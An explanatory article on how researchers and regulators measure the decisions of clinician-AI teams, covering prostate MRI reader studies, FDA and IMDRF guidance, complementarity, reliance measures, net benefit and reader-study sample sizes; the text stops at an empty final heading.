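# Measuring and predicting how well clinicians perform with AI systems, and the engineering and interface practices behind it

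## What a clinician-AI team is and what regulators ask of it

A clinician-AI team is a clinician and an AI system working on the same case, with the clinician making the final decision. The system may outline suspicious areas on a scan, for example, or use the hospital record to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Clinicians sometimes follow a wrong output and sometimes overrule a correct one, so the software's accuracy alone does not determine how good the team's decisions will be.

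Researchers measure the joint decisions of these teams, try to predict them before a hospital starts using a system, and look for ways to improve them. Much of the evidence comes from radiology, which has by far the most AI products of any specialty.

### One set of scans, three results

Radiologists use MRI to help decide which men with suspected prostate cancer need a biopsy. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries and drew on 360 past examinations. Each reader judged 60 examinations twice, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. With AI, the reader also saw a map of suspicious spots laid over the scan and a score from 1 to 10 for the patient. This kind of experiment is called a reader study: several clinicians judge the same past cases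 with and without AI.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the unaided clinician, deciding without the AI's output, averaged 0.882, and the team averaged 0.916. The AI alone, with its output taken unchanged as the decision, scored 0.947. The team therefore scored about 0.03 higher than the clinician and about 0.03 lower than the AI, so whether it succeeded depends on which of them it is compared with. The study did not find complementarity, in which a team outperforms both of its members.

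The readers gave different scores in the two conditions in a third of their 3,660 evaluations, lowering the score slightly more often than they raised it. Some of these differences must be ordinary inconsistency, since a radiologist who rereads a scan a month later will change some scores even without AI. But the average moved in the right direction.

AI does not always improve readers' performance. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) describes a similar comparison with a commercial system, six readers and 100 patients. The readers scored 0.87 with AI and 0.86 without, a difference well within chance. A study that small could easily miss a gain of 0.03, so this result does not contradict the earlier one. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a gain measured with one system and one group of readers will hold for another.

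### Four ways to divide the work

In both prostate studies, radiologists could see the AI output while they read the scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, calls this concurrent reading. Its guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on images, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), distinguishes this from second reading, in which the clinician interprets the scan as usual before seeing the marks.

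A second reader checks for oversights, but the clinician has to look at the case again. If the rules only allow the clinician to add findings at that point, the team cannot miss anything the clinician had already found, but it can raise more false alarms. The FDA recommends that makers justify any such rule by reference to clinical practice. The first program authorised in the US for characterising suspicious lesions was QuantX in 2017, for use as a second reader of breast MRI, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff.

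When AI is the first reader, the software goes through the images and the clinician examines only what it has marked. This can save the most time, but the team can't find any disease that the software missed.

AI can also triage scans by moving those with a probable emergency to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, and ideally the readings stay the same and only the waiting times change. The outcome to measure is therefore time to diagnosis or treatment, including the delay for urgent cases that the software ranked low. The FDA gives triage software its own device category.

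Real programmes mix these arrangements. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, the AI software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the radiologists also saw the software's marks on the image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram.

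The FDA's list of things that may affect performance also includes smaller details, such as the number, size and shape of the marks and whether the user knows which abnormalities the software looks for. Clinicians may therefore perform differently with two products that use the same algorithm.

### The basic measures

Six terms recur in nearly every study. The examples come from the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, except the last, which is invented.

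| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease whose result is positive | 122 men had significant cancer; the unaided readers' 94.3% corresponds to about 115 of them |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whose result is negative | 238 men had no significant cancer; the unaided readers' 46.7% corresponds to about 111 of them |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher suspicion score than a random patient without it | 0.882 means the right order in about 88 of 100 such pairs |
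| Prevalence | Share of the group that has the disease | 122 of 360 men, or 34% |
| Reference standard | Best available answer against which to score a decision | For 48 men, the surgically removed prostate; for 61 men without a biopsy, at least three years of follow-up |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event occurs | Of 100 patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the disease |

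A reader who rates suspicion from 0 to 100 could call a scan positive above 30, above 50 or above any other cut-off, and each cut-off gives a different pair of values for sensitivity and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, and the area under it summarizes them in one number. But a clinician acts at one cut-off, so the area can improve while few decisions change. The FDA therefore recommends also reporting sensitivity and specificity, based on an explicit decision by the reader. At the cut-off that Twilt and colleagues chose for their main analysis, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

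How often a positive or negative result is correct depends on how common the disease is. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) covers 959 men at a referral centre, of whom 86.5% had significant cancer. Radiologists there had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, and their negative readings were correct only 45% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 34%, negative readings would be correct about 91% of the time. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when prevalence is this high. The radiologists reached 85.9% and the AI 84.0%, but calling every man positive would have reached 86.5%.

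This matters for reader studies, which researchers often enrich with diseased cases to keep the studies to a manageable size. The FDA warns that enrichment will probably make readers perform differently than they do in practice.

An AI score on a screen is easy to mistake for a probability. The 1-to-10 score in the study by Twilt and colleagues is a rank. The researchers set the scale so that each step contained a tenth of an earlier group of patients. A score of 7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance of cancer. The study's readers received an explanation beforehand, but a busy hospital clinician may not.

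The reference standard limits all the other measures. In screening, most people with a negative result never have a biopsy, so researchers wait for interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The MASAI trial, with 105,915 participants, had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

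### What regulators ask for

In its *Horizon Scanning Case Study*, the MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices in Britain, describes a growing number of AI products and a lack of consensus in the field. It began discussing the matter with other regulators, and in October 2021 it published ten principles with the FDA and Health Canada, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. In Principle 7, which covers the human-AI team, the regulators wanted the emphasis for any model with a "human in the loop" to be on the team's performance "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". They mentioned only two other matters there, human factors and whether people can interpret the output.

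The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, issued its own version in January 2025. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), also known as N88, keeps the ten-principle format but expands principle 7 and drops its condition about a human in the loop. Assessment should take place in the context of the intended use environment and the clinical workflow, and should account for users' skill and expertise, how well they understand the output and its limits, and how much autonomy the device has. It should also account for misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee and for overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong and the clinician would have been right. The FDA now presents the IMDRF principles on its page about good machine learning practice.

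The prostate data support adding user skill. AI assistance raised the area under the curve by 0.053 for non-expert readers and by 0.018 for experts. A maker who tested only one group and applied the result to the other would have the wrong figure.

Both sets of principles are advisory. A binding US rule covers a narrower group of devices, "medical image analyzers", which include software that marks possible breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay. Their makers must show that the device improves reader performance in the intended use population. For AI devices in general, the FDA has so far only made recommendations, in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft suggests that the model's performance by itself may carry more weight for more autonomous devices. For devices that support a clinician, it suggests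 the question may be whether the user performs at least as well with the new device as alone or with another device.

That comparison leaves out the AI alone. The prostate system would pass the FDA's test because the team outperformed the unaided readers, even though the AI alone scored higher than the team. Leaving it out is defensible where nobody proposes to let the AI decide alone, but then the test doesn't measure how much of the AI's accuracy is lost when clinicians use its output to make a decision.

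The draft is not yet final. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the FDA has made finalising it a priority for fiscal 2027. The agency is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify, in which a device would undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation.

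### A stronger claim

The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit association of life-science companies, went further in 2022 with *MS3*, a page of guidance on whether a model produces sensible answers. The page draws on an article by Chas Nelson and Lucille Valentine of gliff.ai, a company that sold a platform for developing medical AI. They say the end-use team's performance should be "measurable and predictable", and that good software engineering and user experience practices should ensure this.

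Nelson and Valentine distinguish two teams that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to conflate. The development team builds the system. Its experts label the data, guide successive rounds of training and judge whether the test results make sense. The end-use team is the clinician and the finished system, working on real patients. Nelson describes this second team as "AI-in-the-loop", meaning that the clinician leads the process and the AI supplies output that the clinician can interpret and challenge. The distinction matters for testing because a radiologist who has spent a year labelling scans for a product knows its weaknesses, so their results with it are a poor guide to those of a colleague who is new to it.

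The alliance's overview page, *Good Machine Learning Practices (GMLP)*, equates "AI-in-the-loop" with the FDA's principle 7 "exactly". The comparison is fair for the focus on the team, but neither version of principle 7 demands predictability. The FDA's 2025 draft does call for the device to perform "predictably and reliably" in its target population. Predicting the team's performance also requires predicting the clinician's behaviour, which is harder to forecast and which software engineering only partly controls. Nelson and Valentine state their claim as a norm and cite no study showing that anyone can meet it. They also had a commercial interest in the engineering half of that claim. In Bionow's *A Leap Forward in Best Practice for Medical AI Development*, Valentine argued that the 2021 principles strengthened the case for a first-rate system for managing AI development, the kind of product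 gliff.ai offered.

### How little of this anyone has tested on patients

A count from August 2026 suggests how far the evidence falls short of these aims. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, although their own table lists four of those 34 as having a retrospective design. Only three trials had a patient-centred main outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

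Most of the devices came to market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route generally does not require a new prospective trial.

The count probably misses some trials, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages. They could have missed a trial that a university ran after clearance, or a maker's unpublished work. The count also mostly excludes reader studies on past cases. The FDA describes these studies as the usual main evidence for imaging aids, so an unknown number of the other 1,323 devices may well have shown a gain over the unaided clinician in a test setting. Evidence from use in practice is much scarcer. A trial that compares deaths or serious illness with and without a decision aid measures the clinician-AI team, even if its designers didn't think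 of it that way, because the software can affect those outcomes only through what clinicians do with it.

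## Defining how well the team performs

Researchers can score three decision-makers on the same cases: the unaided clinician, the AI alone and the team. Two subtractions then show what working together achieved:

gain over the clinician = team performance − performance of the unaided clinician

gain over the AI = team performance − performance of the AI alone

Performance can mean accuracy, the area under the ROC curve or any other measure on which higher is better, as long as the same measure is used for the clinician, the AI and the team. In the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, the team performed better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone.

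A team achieves complementarity when both gains are positive. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) requires the team's error to be lower than both the clinician's and the AI's on the same data. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely, for any improvement on the AI alone. By that definition, a team with 85% accuracy would qualify if the AI scored 80% and the clinician 90%, although patients would do better with the clinician alone.

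Studies that report only the team's gain over the clinician can't show that the team is the best arrangement, because they don't compare the team with the AI alone. The comparison in the FDA's draft guidance also leaves this out.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer. The numbers are invented.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
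| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 680 | 70 | 750 |
| Clinician wrong | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The clinician alone scores 75% and the AI alone 85%. When they work as a team, the clinician sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, and we can assume that the clinician keeps the shared answer. The team's score therefore depends on how the clinician resolves the 240 disagreements.

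Suppose the clinician settles on the right answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI was right at first, and in 60% of those where only the clinician was. The clinician then adopts 102 of the AI's 170 corrections and keeps 42 of the 70 correct answers that the AI disputes. The team gets 680 + 102 + 42 = 824 cases right, or 82.4%. Its gain is +7.4 percentage points over the clinician alone and −2.6 over the AI alone.

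A clinician who settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin would also gain 5 points, getting 680 + 85 + 35 = 800 cases right, or 80%. Almost any habit of listening to the AI helps when it is more accurate than the clinician, so a study that reported only the first figure would look like a clear success even if its clinicians settled disagreements no better than a coin toss.

A clinician who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can be right in at most 92% of cases, because at least one of the two is right in 920 of the 1,000. Ferrario and colleagues point out that discussion with the AI could lead to an answer that neither proposed at first, if there are more than two possible diagnoses or the answer is a measurement such as the size of a tumour.

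To beat the AI, the number of their own right answers a clinician keeps when the AI disagrees must exceed the number of AI corrections they reject. A clinician who adopts 80% of the AI's 170 corrections rejects 34, so they must keep more than 34 (about 49%) of their own 70 right answers. If they adopt only 60%, they reject 68 and must keep at least 69 of the 70, which is nearly impossible. A clinician who is equally good at accepting corrections and keeping their own right answers must side with the right answer in about 71% of these disagreements.

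### Overreliance and underreliance

The same table gives the rates of overreliance and underreliance. In the 60% example, the clinician follows the AI on 28 of the 70 cases where the AI is wrong and the clinician was initially right, so the overreliance rate is 40%. The clinician rejects 68 of the AI's 170 corrections, so the underreliance rate is also 40%.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring the successes instead. Relative AI reliance is the share of the AI's corrections that the person adopts, and relative self-reliance is the share of their own right answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong. Both are 60% here. Both measures leave out cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

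Other researchers divide by different totals. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) defines "accept-on-wrong" as the share of all wrong AI answers that end up as the final decision. This includes the 80 cases in which the clinician made the same mistake without help, so the rate in the example is (28 + 80) / 150, or 72%. The matching rate for rejecting correct advice is 68 / 850, or 8%. The clinician's two types of error looked evenly balanced before, but with these totals the same decisions seem to show severe overreliance and very little underreliance.

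Schemmer and colleagues prefer the narrower count for an ethical reason. They argue that it matters whether the AI led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. This seems right for judging the effect of introducing a system. The broader count is still useful for measuring how many of the AI's mistakes get past the clinician and reach the patient.

Researchers have not settled on either approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the broader approach and ten used the narrower one. The other two sorted all eight combinations of first answer, AI advice and final answer by whether following or resisting the AI had helped or harmed. Thirteen of the studies measured overreliance, and only eight measured underreliance. Participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, so researchers have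 mostly used these measures with people who lack expertise in the task.

The measures also require different data. To calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, researchers need the clinician's initial answer from before the AI's output appears, which concurrent reading doesn't provide.

| Measure | Calculation in the example | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | 102 of 170 AI corrections adopted | 60% |
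| Relative self-reliance | 42 of 70 right answers kept | 60% |
| Accept-on-wrong | 108 of 150 wrong AI answers accepted | 72% |
| Reject-on-correct | 68 of 850 right AI answers rejected | 8% |
| Switch fraction | 130 of 240 disagreements settled in the AI's favour | 54% |
| Agreement fraction | 890 of 1,000 final decisions match the AI | 89% |

The two gains follow from these counts. The AI corrects 102 of the clinician's mistakes and causes 28 new ones, a net improvement of 74 cases, or 7.4 points. The clinician corrects 42 of the AI's mistakes but rejects 68 of its correct answers, a net loss of 26 cases, or 2.6 points. The four counts are more informative than the gains alone, since a gain of 74 cases could also come from 74 corrections and no new mistakes.

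A single score that merges the two kinds of reliance can rise without clear evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, adding explanations to the AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In one of the comparisons, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

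In the worked example, a clinician who follows the AI in 80% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, gets 680 + 136 + 14 = 830 cases right, more than the 824 of the clinician who had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

### Agreement with the AI

The agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the AI's output, is the simplest measure to log in a hospital. It is also the only formula in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people's misjudgement of their own competence, that needs neither a first answer nor a reference standard. However, it is little help in judging whether the agreement was wise.

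In the example, the final decision matches the AI in 89% of cases, made up of 760 where the two agreed from the start and 130 where the clinician switched to the AI's answer. The agreement rate is the same whether those switches were right or wrong, but the team's accuracy changes. If all 130 switches were to correct advice, the clinician would keep their own answer in the 70 cases where only they were right, and the team would score 88%, better than either member alone. If the clinician instead switched in all 70 of those cases and in only 60 where the AI was right, the team would score 74%, worse than the clinician alone.

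Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the general relationship between following an AI's advice and final accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong would average 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than the 70% they would get by always following the AI.

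How often a clinician agrees with an AI limits how accurate the clinician's decisions can be. On yes-or-no questions, a clinician who follows an 85%-accurate AI in fewer than 70% of cases can't beat it, because more than half of the overrides must be wrong. A clinician who always follows the AI will match its accuracy exactly.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure, Q, that separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Q is 0 for the lowest accuracy possible at a given agreement rate and 1 for the highest. With an 85%-accurate AI and 89% agreement, accuracy can range from 74% to 96%, so the clinician in the example has a Q of 0.38. Choosing at random would give about 0.15. The top of the range is 96% rather than 88% because Q doesn't account for what the clinician would have decided unaided. This makes Q cruder than the measures based on a first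 answer, but researchers can calculate it for concurrent reading.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation, but they compare people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. They split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish the cases. When they applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, only a small part of the loss came from the wrong amount of reliance, so urging those participants to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would have recovered little.

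This split can be applied roughly to the example by using the 92% ceiling in place of the rational decision-maker. The team falls 9.6 points short of that ceiling. A clinician who switched just as often but always on the right cases would reach 88%, so 4 points of the gap come from switching too rarely and 5.6 from switching on the wrong cases.

Lee calls the whole 9.6 points avoidable error, which is too harsh, although Lee does treat the ceiling as an upper bound and not a target. Reaching 92% requires knowing who is right in every disagreement. If nothing in the scan or the patient's history shows who is right, the most accurate policy is to always follow the AI, which scores 85%. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is harder to calculate, but it doesn't penalize clinicians for lacking information that nobody had.

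### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. Few patients or clinicians would weigh them equally. Net benefit, a measure from decision analysis, corrects for this by asking at what risk of disease it becomes worthwhile to act, for example by taking a biopsy. If the answer is 10%, then finding one cancer justifies nine unnecessary biopsies, and each false alarm costs one ninth as much as a detected cancer is worth. In general, for a threshold risk p:

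net benefit = cancers found − false alarms × p / (1 − p)

Dividing by the number of patients gives the net benefit per patient. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in the worked example have cancer, and the clinician leans towards caution when the AI disagrees. The errors could then be distributed as follows, with net benefit stated per 1,000 patients.

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 50% |
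| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided clinician | 160 | 40 | 210 | 75.0% | 137 | −50 |
| AI alone | 140 | 60 | 90 | 85.0% | 130 | 50 |
| Team | 170 | 30 | 146 | 82.4% | 154 | 24 |

At a threshold of 10%, the team has the highest net benefit of the three and the AI alone the lowest, so the team has complementarity in net benefit though not in accuracy. At 50%, where one false alarm cancels out one detected cancer, the AI alone is best again. The team finds 30 more cancers than the AI but raises 56 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a cancer is at least about 1.9 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

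Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and researchers who choose it after seeing the results can pick one that favours the result they prefer. It is better to fix the threshold in advance or to report results across a range of thresholds. Both gains should then be calculated at the same threshold.

Accuracy also doesn't account for the time a team takes. Ferrario and colleagues suggest taking the team's improvement over its better member and subtracting the time or money the interaction takes, multiplied by a rate the institution sets. Suppose a team makes errors in 14% of cases and its better member in 15%, and the extra review takes two minutes per case. A hospital that requires at least 0.4 percentage points of improvement per minute would compute 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and accept the arrangement. If the review took three minutes, the result would be −0.2. The hospital could set the rate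 by internal policy, derive it from the thresholds that health economists use, or consult experts and patients.

This makes the trade-off explicit, but the formula only applies to teams that already have complementarity, so it can't measure the benefit of an arrangement that leaves accuracy unchanged but saves the radiologist half an hour a day. In a busy screening programme, that time saving may be the main reason for buying the software.

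An average can also hide large differences between clinicians and between patients. If five radiologists gain 8 points with an AI and five lose 4, the average gain is 2 points, but a hospital that employs only the second five would see performance fall. In a hypothetical example with two patient groups, the AI alone is more accurate than the clinicians alone for both. The team raises accuracy from the AI's 85% to 88% for the 900 patients in the larger group, but lowers it from 80% to 70% for the 100 patients in the smaller one. Overall accuracy rises by 1.7 points, so the team achieves complementarity even though it serves the smaller group much worse than the AI alone would. Studies should therefore report gains by both clinician experience and patient group, even though the smaller numbers make each estimate less certain.

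Rare disasters are even harder to measure. One missed brain haemorrhage among 1,000 scans changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, the same as one unnecessary follow-up scan. Net benefit helps only if researchers weight the missed haemorrhage separately. Even if a study of 1,000 cases contains no such failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

Lee proposes counting near-misses as well, meaning high-risk cases in which the AI was wrong but the final decision was right. Near-misses are more frequent than disasters, so counting them can give an earlier warning. But a rising count may mean that the AI is making more dangerous mistakes or that clinicians are catching more of them, so it needs to be reported with the number of high-risk cases in which nobody caught the AI's mistake.

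### Complementarity as the only goal

Partly because of some of these gaps, Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity should not be the gold standard for human-AI decisions. Their most persuasive objection is that it only compares the team with the clinician and the AI working alone. If the clinician and the AI each score 55% and the team scores 60%, the team achieves complementarity even though it is wrong in four cases out of ten. If the clinician scores 90%, the AI 98% and the team 97.5%, the team does not achieve it. If the AI is perfect, complementarity is impossible because no team can outperform it.

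It is also a yes-or-no property, so an improvement of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of ten points. Researchers can establish it only afterwards, once they have the reference standard. A clinician can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI for a particular patient, and it may disappear when the maker updates the software or clinicians change their habits. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of ordinary accuracy.

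Their remaining objection is that existing theories cover the differences in information and abilities between people and AI systems, but not how the two combine their answers into one. That makes it hard to predict when complementarity will appear.

Their alternative draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Here, the process is the clinician and the AI working together under a fixed procedure. A patient has good reason to accept the team's diagnosis if the procedure is reliable for that kind of diagnosis. Past complementarity is evidence of reliability, but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Other evidence includes whether the AI's training labels make medical sense, whether anyone has validated the team in the intended setting, and whether the hospital trains users, monitors errors and controls updates.

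Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who uses software to compare voices. The examiner and the software nearly always agree, and further checking brings tiny improvements but delays court cases. The laboratory is right to care more about sound procedures than about these small gains. For similar reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity by law.

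This is a good case against using complementarity as a pass mark, but a much weaker one against measuring it. A hospital that never calculates how much its clinicians and the AI together improve on the AI alone won't find out that the clinicians are overruling correct advice, however good its procedures are. Ferrario and colleagues' alternative is a checklist of what to document, but they don't weight the items because they say the importance of each depends on the setting. If one team is more accurate and another is better monitored, a hospital can't use the checklist alone to decide which to choose.

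### Broader sets of measures

Two other proposals from 2026 set out what to measure besides the final decision. Lee's proposal is about whether a team is ready for use, and it groups the measures by four questions: what happened, how people used the AI, what went wrong, and what changed over time. The measures in the first two groups are mostly the gains and reliance rates described above, and the last two groups add further measures.

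Lee's category of what went wrong includes signs of whether the safeguards work in practice, such as how often staff reverse a decision after review, refer a case upwards, or fail to refer one when the rules require it. A hospital can count these events without waiting for a reference standard. Lee also includes measures of change over time, which a single reader study cannot provide. These track the same clinicians across sessions to show whether they get better at telling right advice from wrong and whether they keep that skill when a new version of the software arrives.

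Some of Lee's definitions need work. The "calibration gap" is the average distance between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A clinician who is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but would have a gap of 0.32. The retention measure is the absolute change between sessions, so an improvement and an equal decline get the same score. Lee presents the scheme as a starting point that needs validation in each field, and sets no level at which a team counts as ready.

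In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a paper about AI research in general, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks pitting AI against people steer developers towards replacing people. They want researchers to test how much better people do with AI. Their measures cover the team's results, including speed and stability across conditions; the effects on the person; and how smoothly the two work together, such as how well they recover from misunderstandings. They would keep cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening, test intermediate versions with simulated users, and reserve real participants for systems close to use.

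For medicine, the most valuable addition is the effect of working with AI on the clinician's unaided performance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing software developers without AI before and after they have worked with it. Radiologists could similarly read a set of scans unaided before their hospital introduces a system and again a year later. If their unaided accuracy fell while the team's stayed the same, the team's gain over the clinician would grow. Comparing the team with the radiologists' original unaided accuracy would avoid mistaking that for an improvement in the team.

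Their list also includes the user's satisfaction, mental effort and sense of control. These affect whether clinicians keep using a system and how tired they are by the end of a shift. But the list doesn't rank its measures, and a patient would presumably not accept a worse diagnosis so that the radiologist could be more satisfied. In a clinical study, such measures are most useful for choosing between arrangements that are about equally good for patients.

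## Study designs that measure the team

To calculate both gains, researchers need scores for the unaided clinician, the AI alone and the team on the same cases. A reader study can provide all three at modest cost because it uses past cases with known diagnoses. A trial on real patients is more realistic but rarely tests the AI alone, and a hospital that already uses a system normally has only the team's results.

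### Running a reader study

The standard design is a multi-reader, multi-case study. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the cases should come from the patients the test is meant for, and the readers should be typical of those who would use it. The readers should not know which patients have the disease or how common it is in the sample. If a panel of experts supplies the reference standard, its members should be separate from the readers, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* recommends. The panel should also work without the AI's output, because any influence the output had on the panel would inflate the AI's measured accuracy.

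Many studies depart from this. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a 2014 review, covers 51 studies, mostly from before the current wave of AI. In 34 of them, the researchers selected cases by further criteria, and in 11 they deliberately chose difficult ones. The median number of readers was six.

In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read 30 prostate MRI examinations in two sessions four weeks apart. The study used a crossover design, in which the radiologists had AI for 15 of the cases in the first session and for the other 15 in the second. If everyone had read without AI first, any improvement from practice would have looked like a benefit of the AI. The gap between sessions, called the washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. It is often at least a month,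 and researchers also shuffle the order of the cases.

The 16 radiologists split 480 cases, so each case had a single reader. In the more common fully crossed design, every reader reads every case, which takes more of each reader's time but requires fewer cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

In the alternative to a crossover, the reader records an unaided answer, sees the AI's output immediately, and then keeps or revises the answer. This design takes one session and provides the first answer needed to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. It closely matches second reading in practice, but it is a worse guide to concurrent reading, where the clinician sees the output before forming an opinion. Readers who know that help is coming may take less care over the first answer, which would inflate the gain over the clinician. Researchers can't correct for this by reversing the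 order, because readers who have already seen the output can't give an unaided answer.

In *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, an FDA presentation, Gallas (2022) recommends asking readers first for a yes-or-no decision about what to do with the patient, and then for a graded score to build the ROC curve. The score only has to rank the patients, so Gallas advises against asking for probabilities. To test the AI alone, researchers run it on the same cases and compare its output with the same reference standard, using a cut-off they fixed beforehand.

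### Why a few readers are not enough

The readers and the cases in a study are both samples. If six radiologists read 200 scans, the measured gain from the AI would be different with another six radiologists or another 200 scans. To generalize to other radiologists and patients, analysts have to treat both readers and cases as random, which means allowing for sampling error from each.

The usual method is the Obuchowski–Rockette model. It splits each reader's measured score in each condition into the average for that condition, the reader's general skill, the reader's personal response to the condition, and an error. The error reflects which cases happened to be in the sample and how consistently the reader judged them. Because everyone reads the same cases, the errors are correlated, and the model has separate covariances for one reader in both conditions, two readers in the same condition,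 and two readers in different conditions. General skill cancels out when each reader works both with and without AI. With r readers and c cases, the rest simplifies to:

variance of the average gain = A / r + B / c + C / (r × c)

A is the variance of the readers' true gains. B reflects how much the choice of cases shifts the gain for all readers together, and C reflects individual readers' reactions to particular cases and the readers' own inconsistency. Adding cases reduces B and C but not A.

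Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, work through an example in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on 114 patients' MRI scans, using two display formats. The statistics are the same for reading with and without AI. Rearranged into the form above, their estimates for the area under the curve are roughly A = 0.0004, B = 0.024 and C = 0.08. They calculated how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05:

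| Readers | Cases needed | Total readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

With three readers and unlimited cases, the only variance left is A / r, about 0.00013, which gives a standard error of 0.012. The study has only one gain per reader, and three gains are too few to estimate precisely how much readers vary. The usual test therefore requires an average gain at least 4.3 standard errors from zero, compared with about 2 in a large sample. A true gain of 0.05 is only about 4.3 standard errors, so the study would detect it about 60% of the time, even with unlimited cases. By contrast, going from five readers to eight reduces the number of cases needed by 79 and hardly changes the total number of readings.

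Analysts can instead treat the readers as fixed. A study with five readers then needs only 126 cases, but its conclusion applies only to those five people. That may be enough for a hospital choosing software for its own five radiologists. A manufacturer's claim about radiologists in general requires the larger study, for which Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more.

Giving the AI to one group of readers and withholding it from another is less efficient than having every reader work in both conditions, because differences in general skill no longer cancel out. In the same example, the two-group design would need 20 readers and 135 cases to match the second design with eight readers and 134 cases.

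Hillis and Schartz advise reporting a confidence interval as well as whether the difference was significant. The aortic study found a difference of 0.044, with an interval from just below zero to 0.088. This difference was not statistically significant, but the true difference could have been large enough to matter to patients.

### How reader studies can mislead

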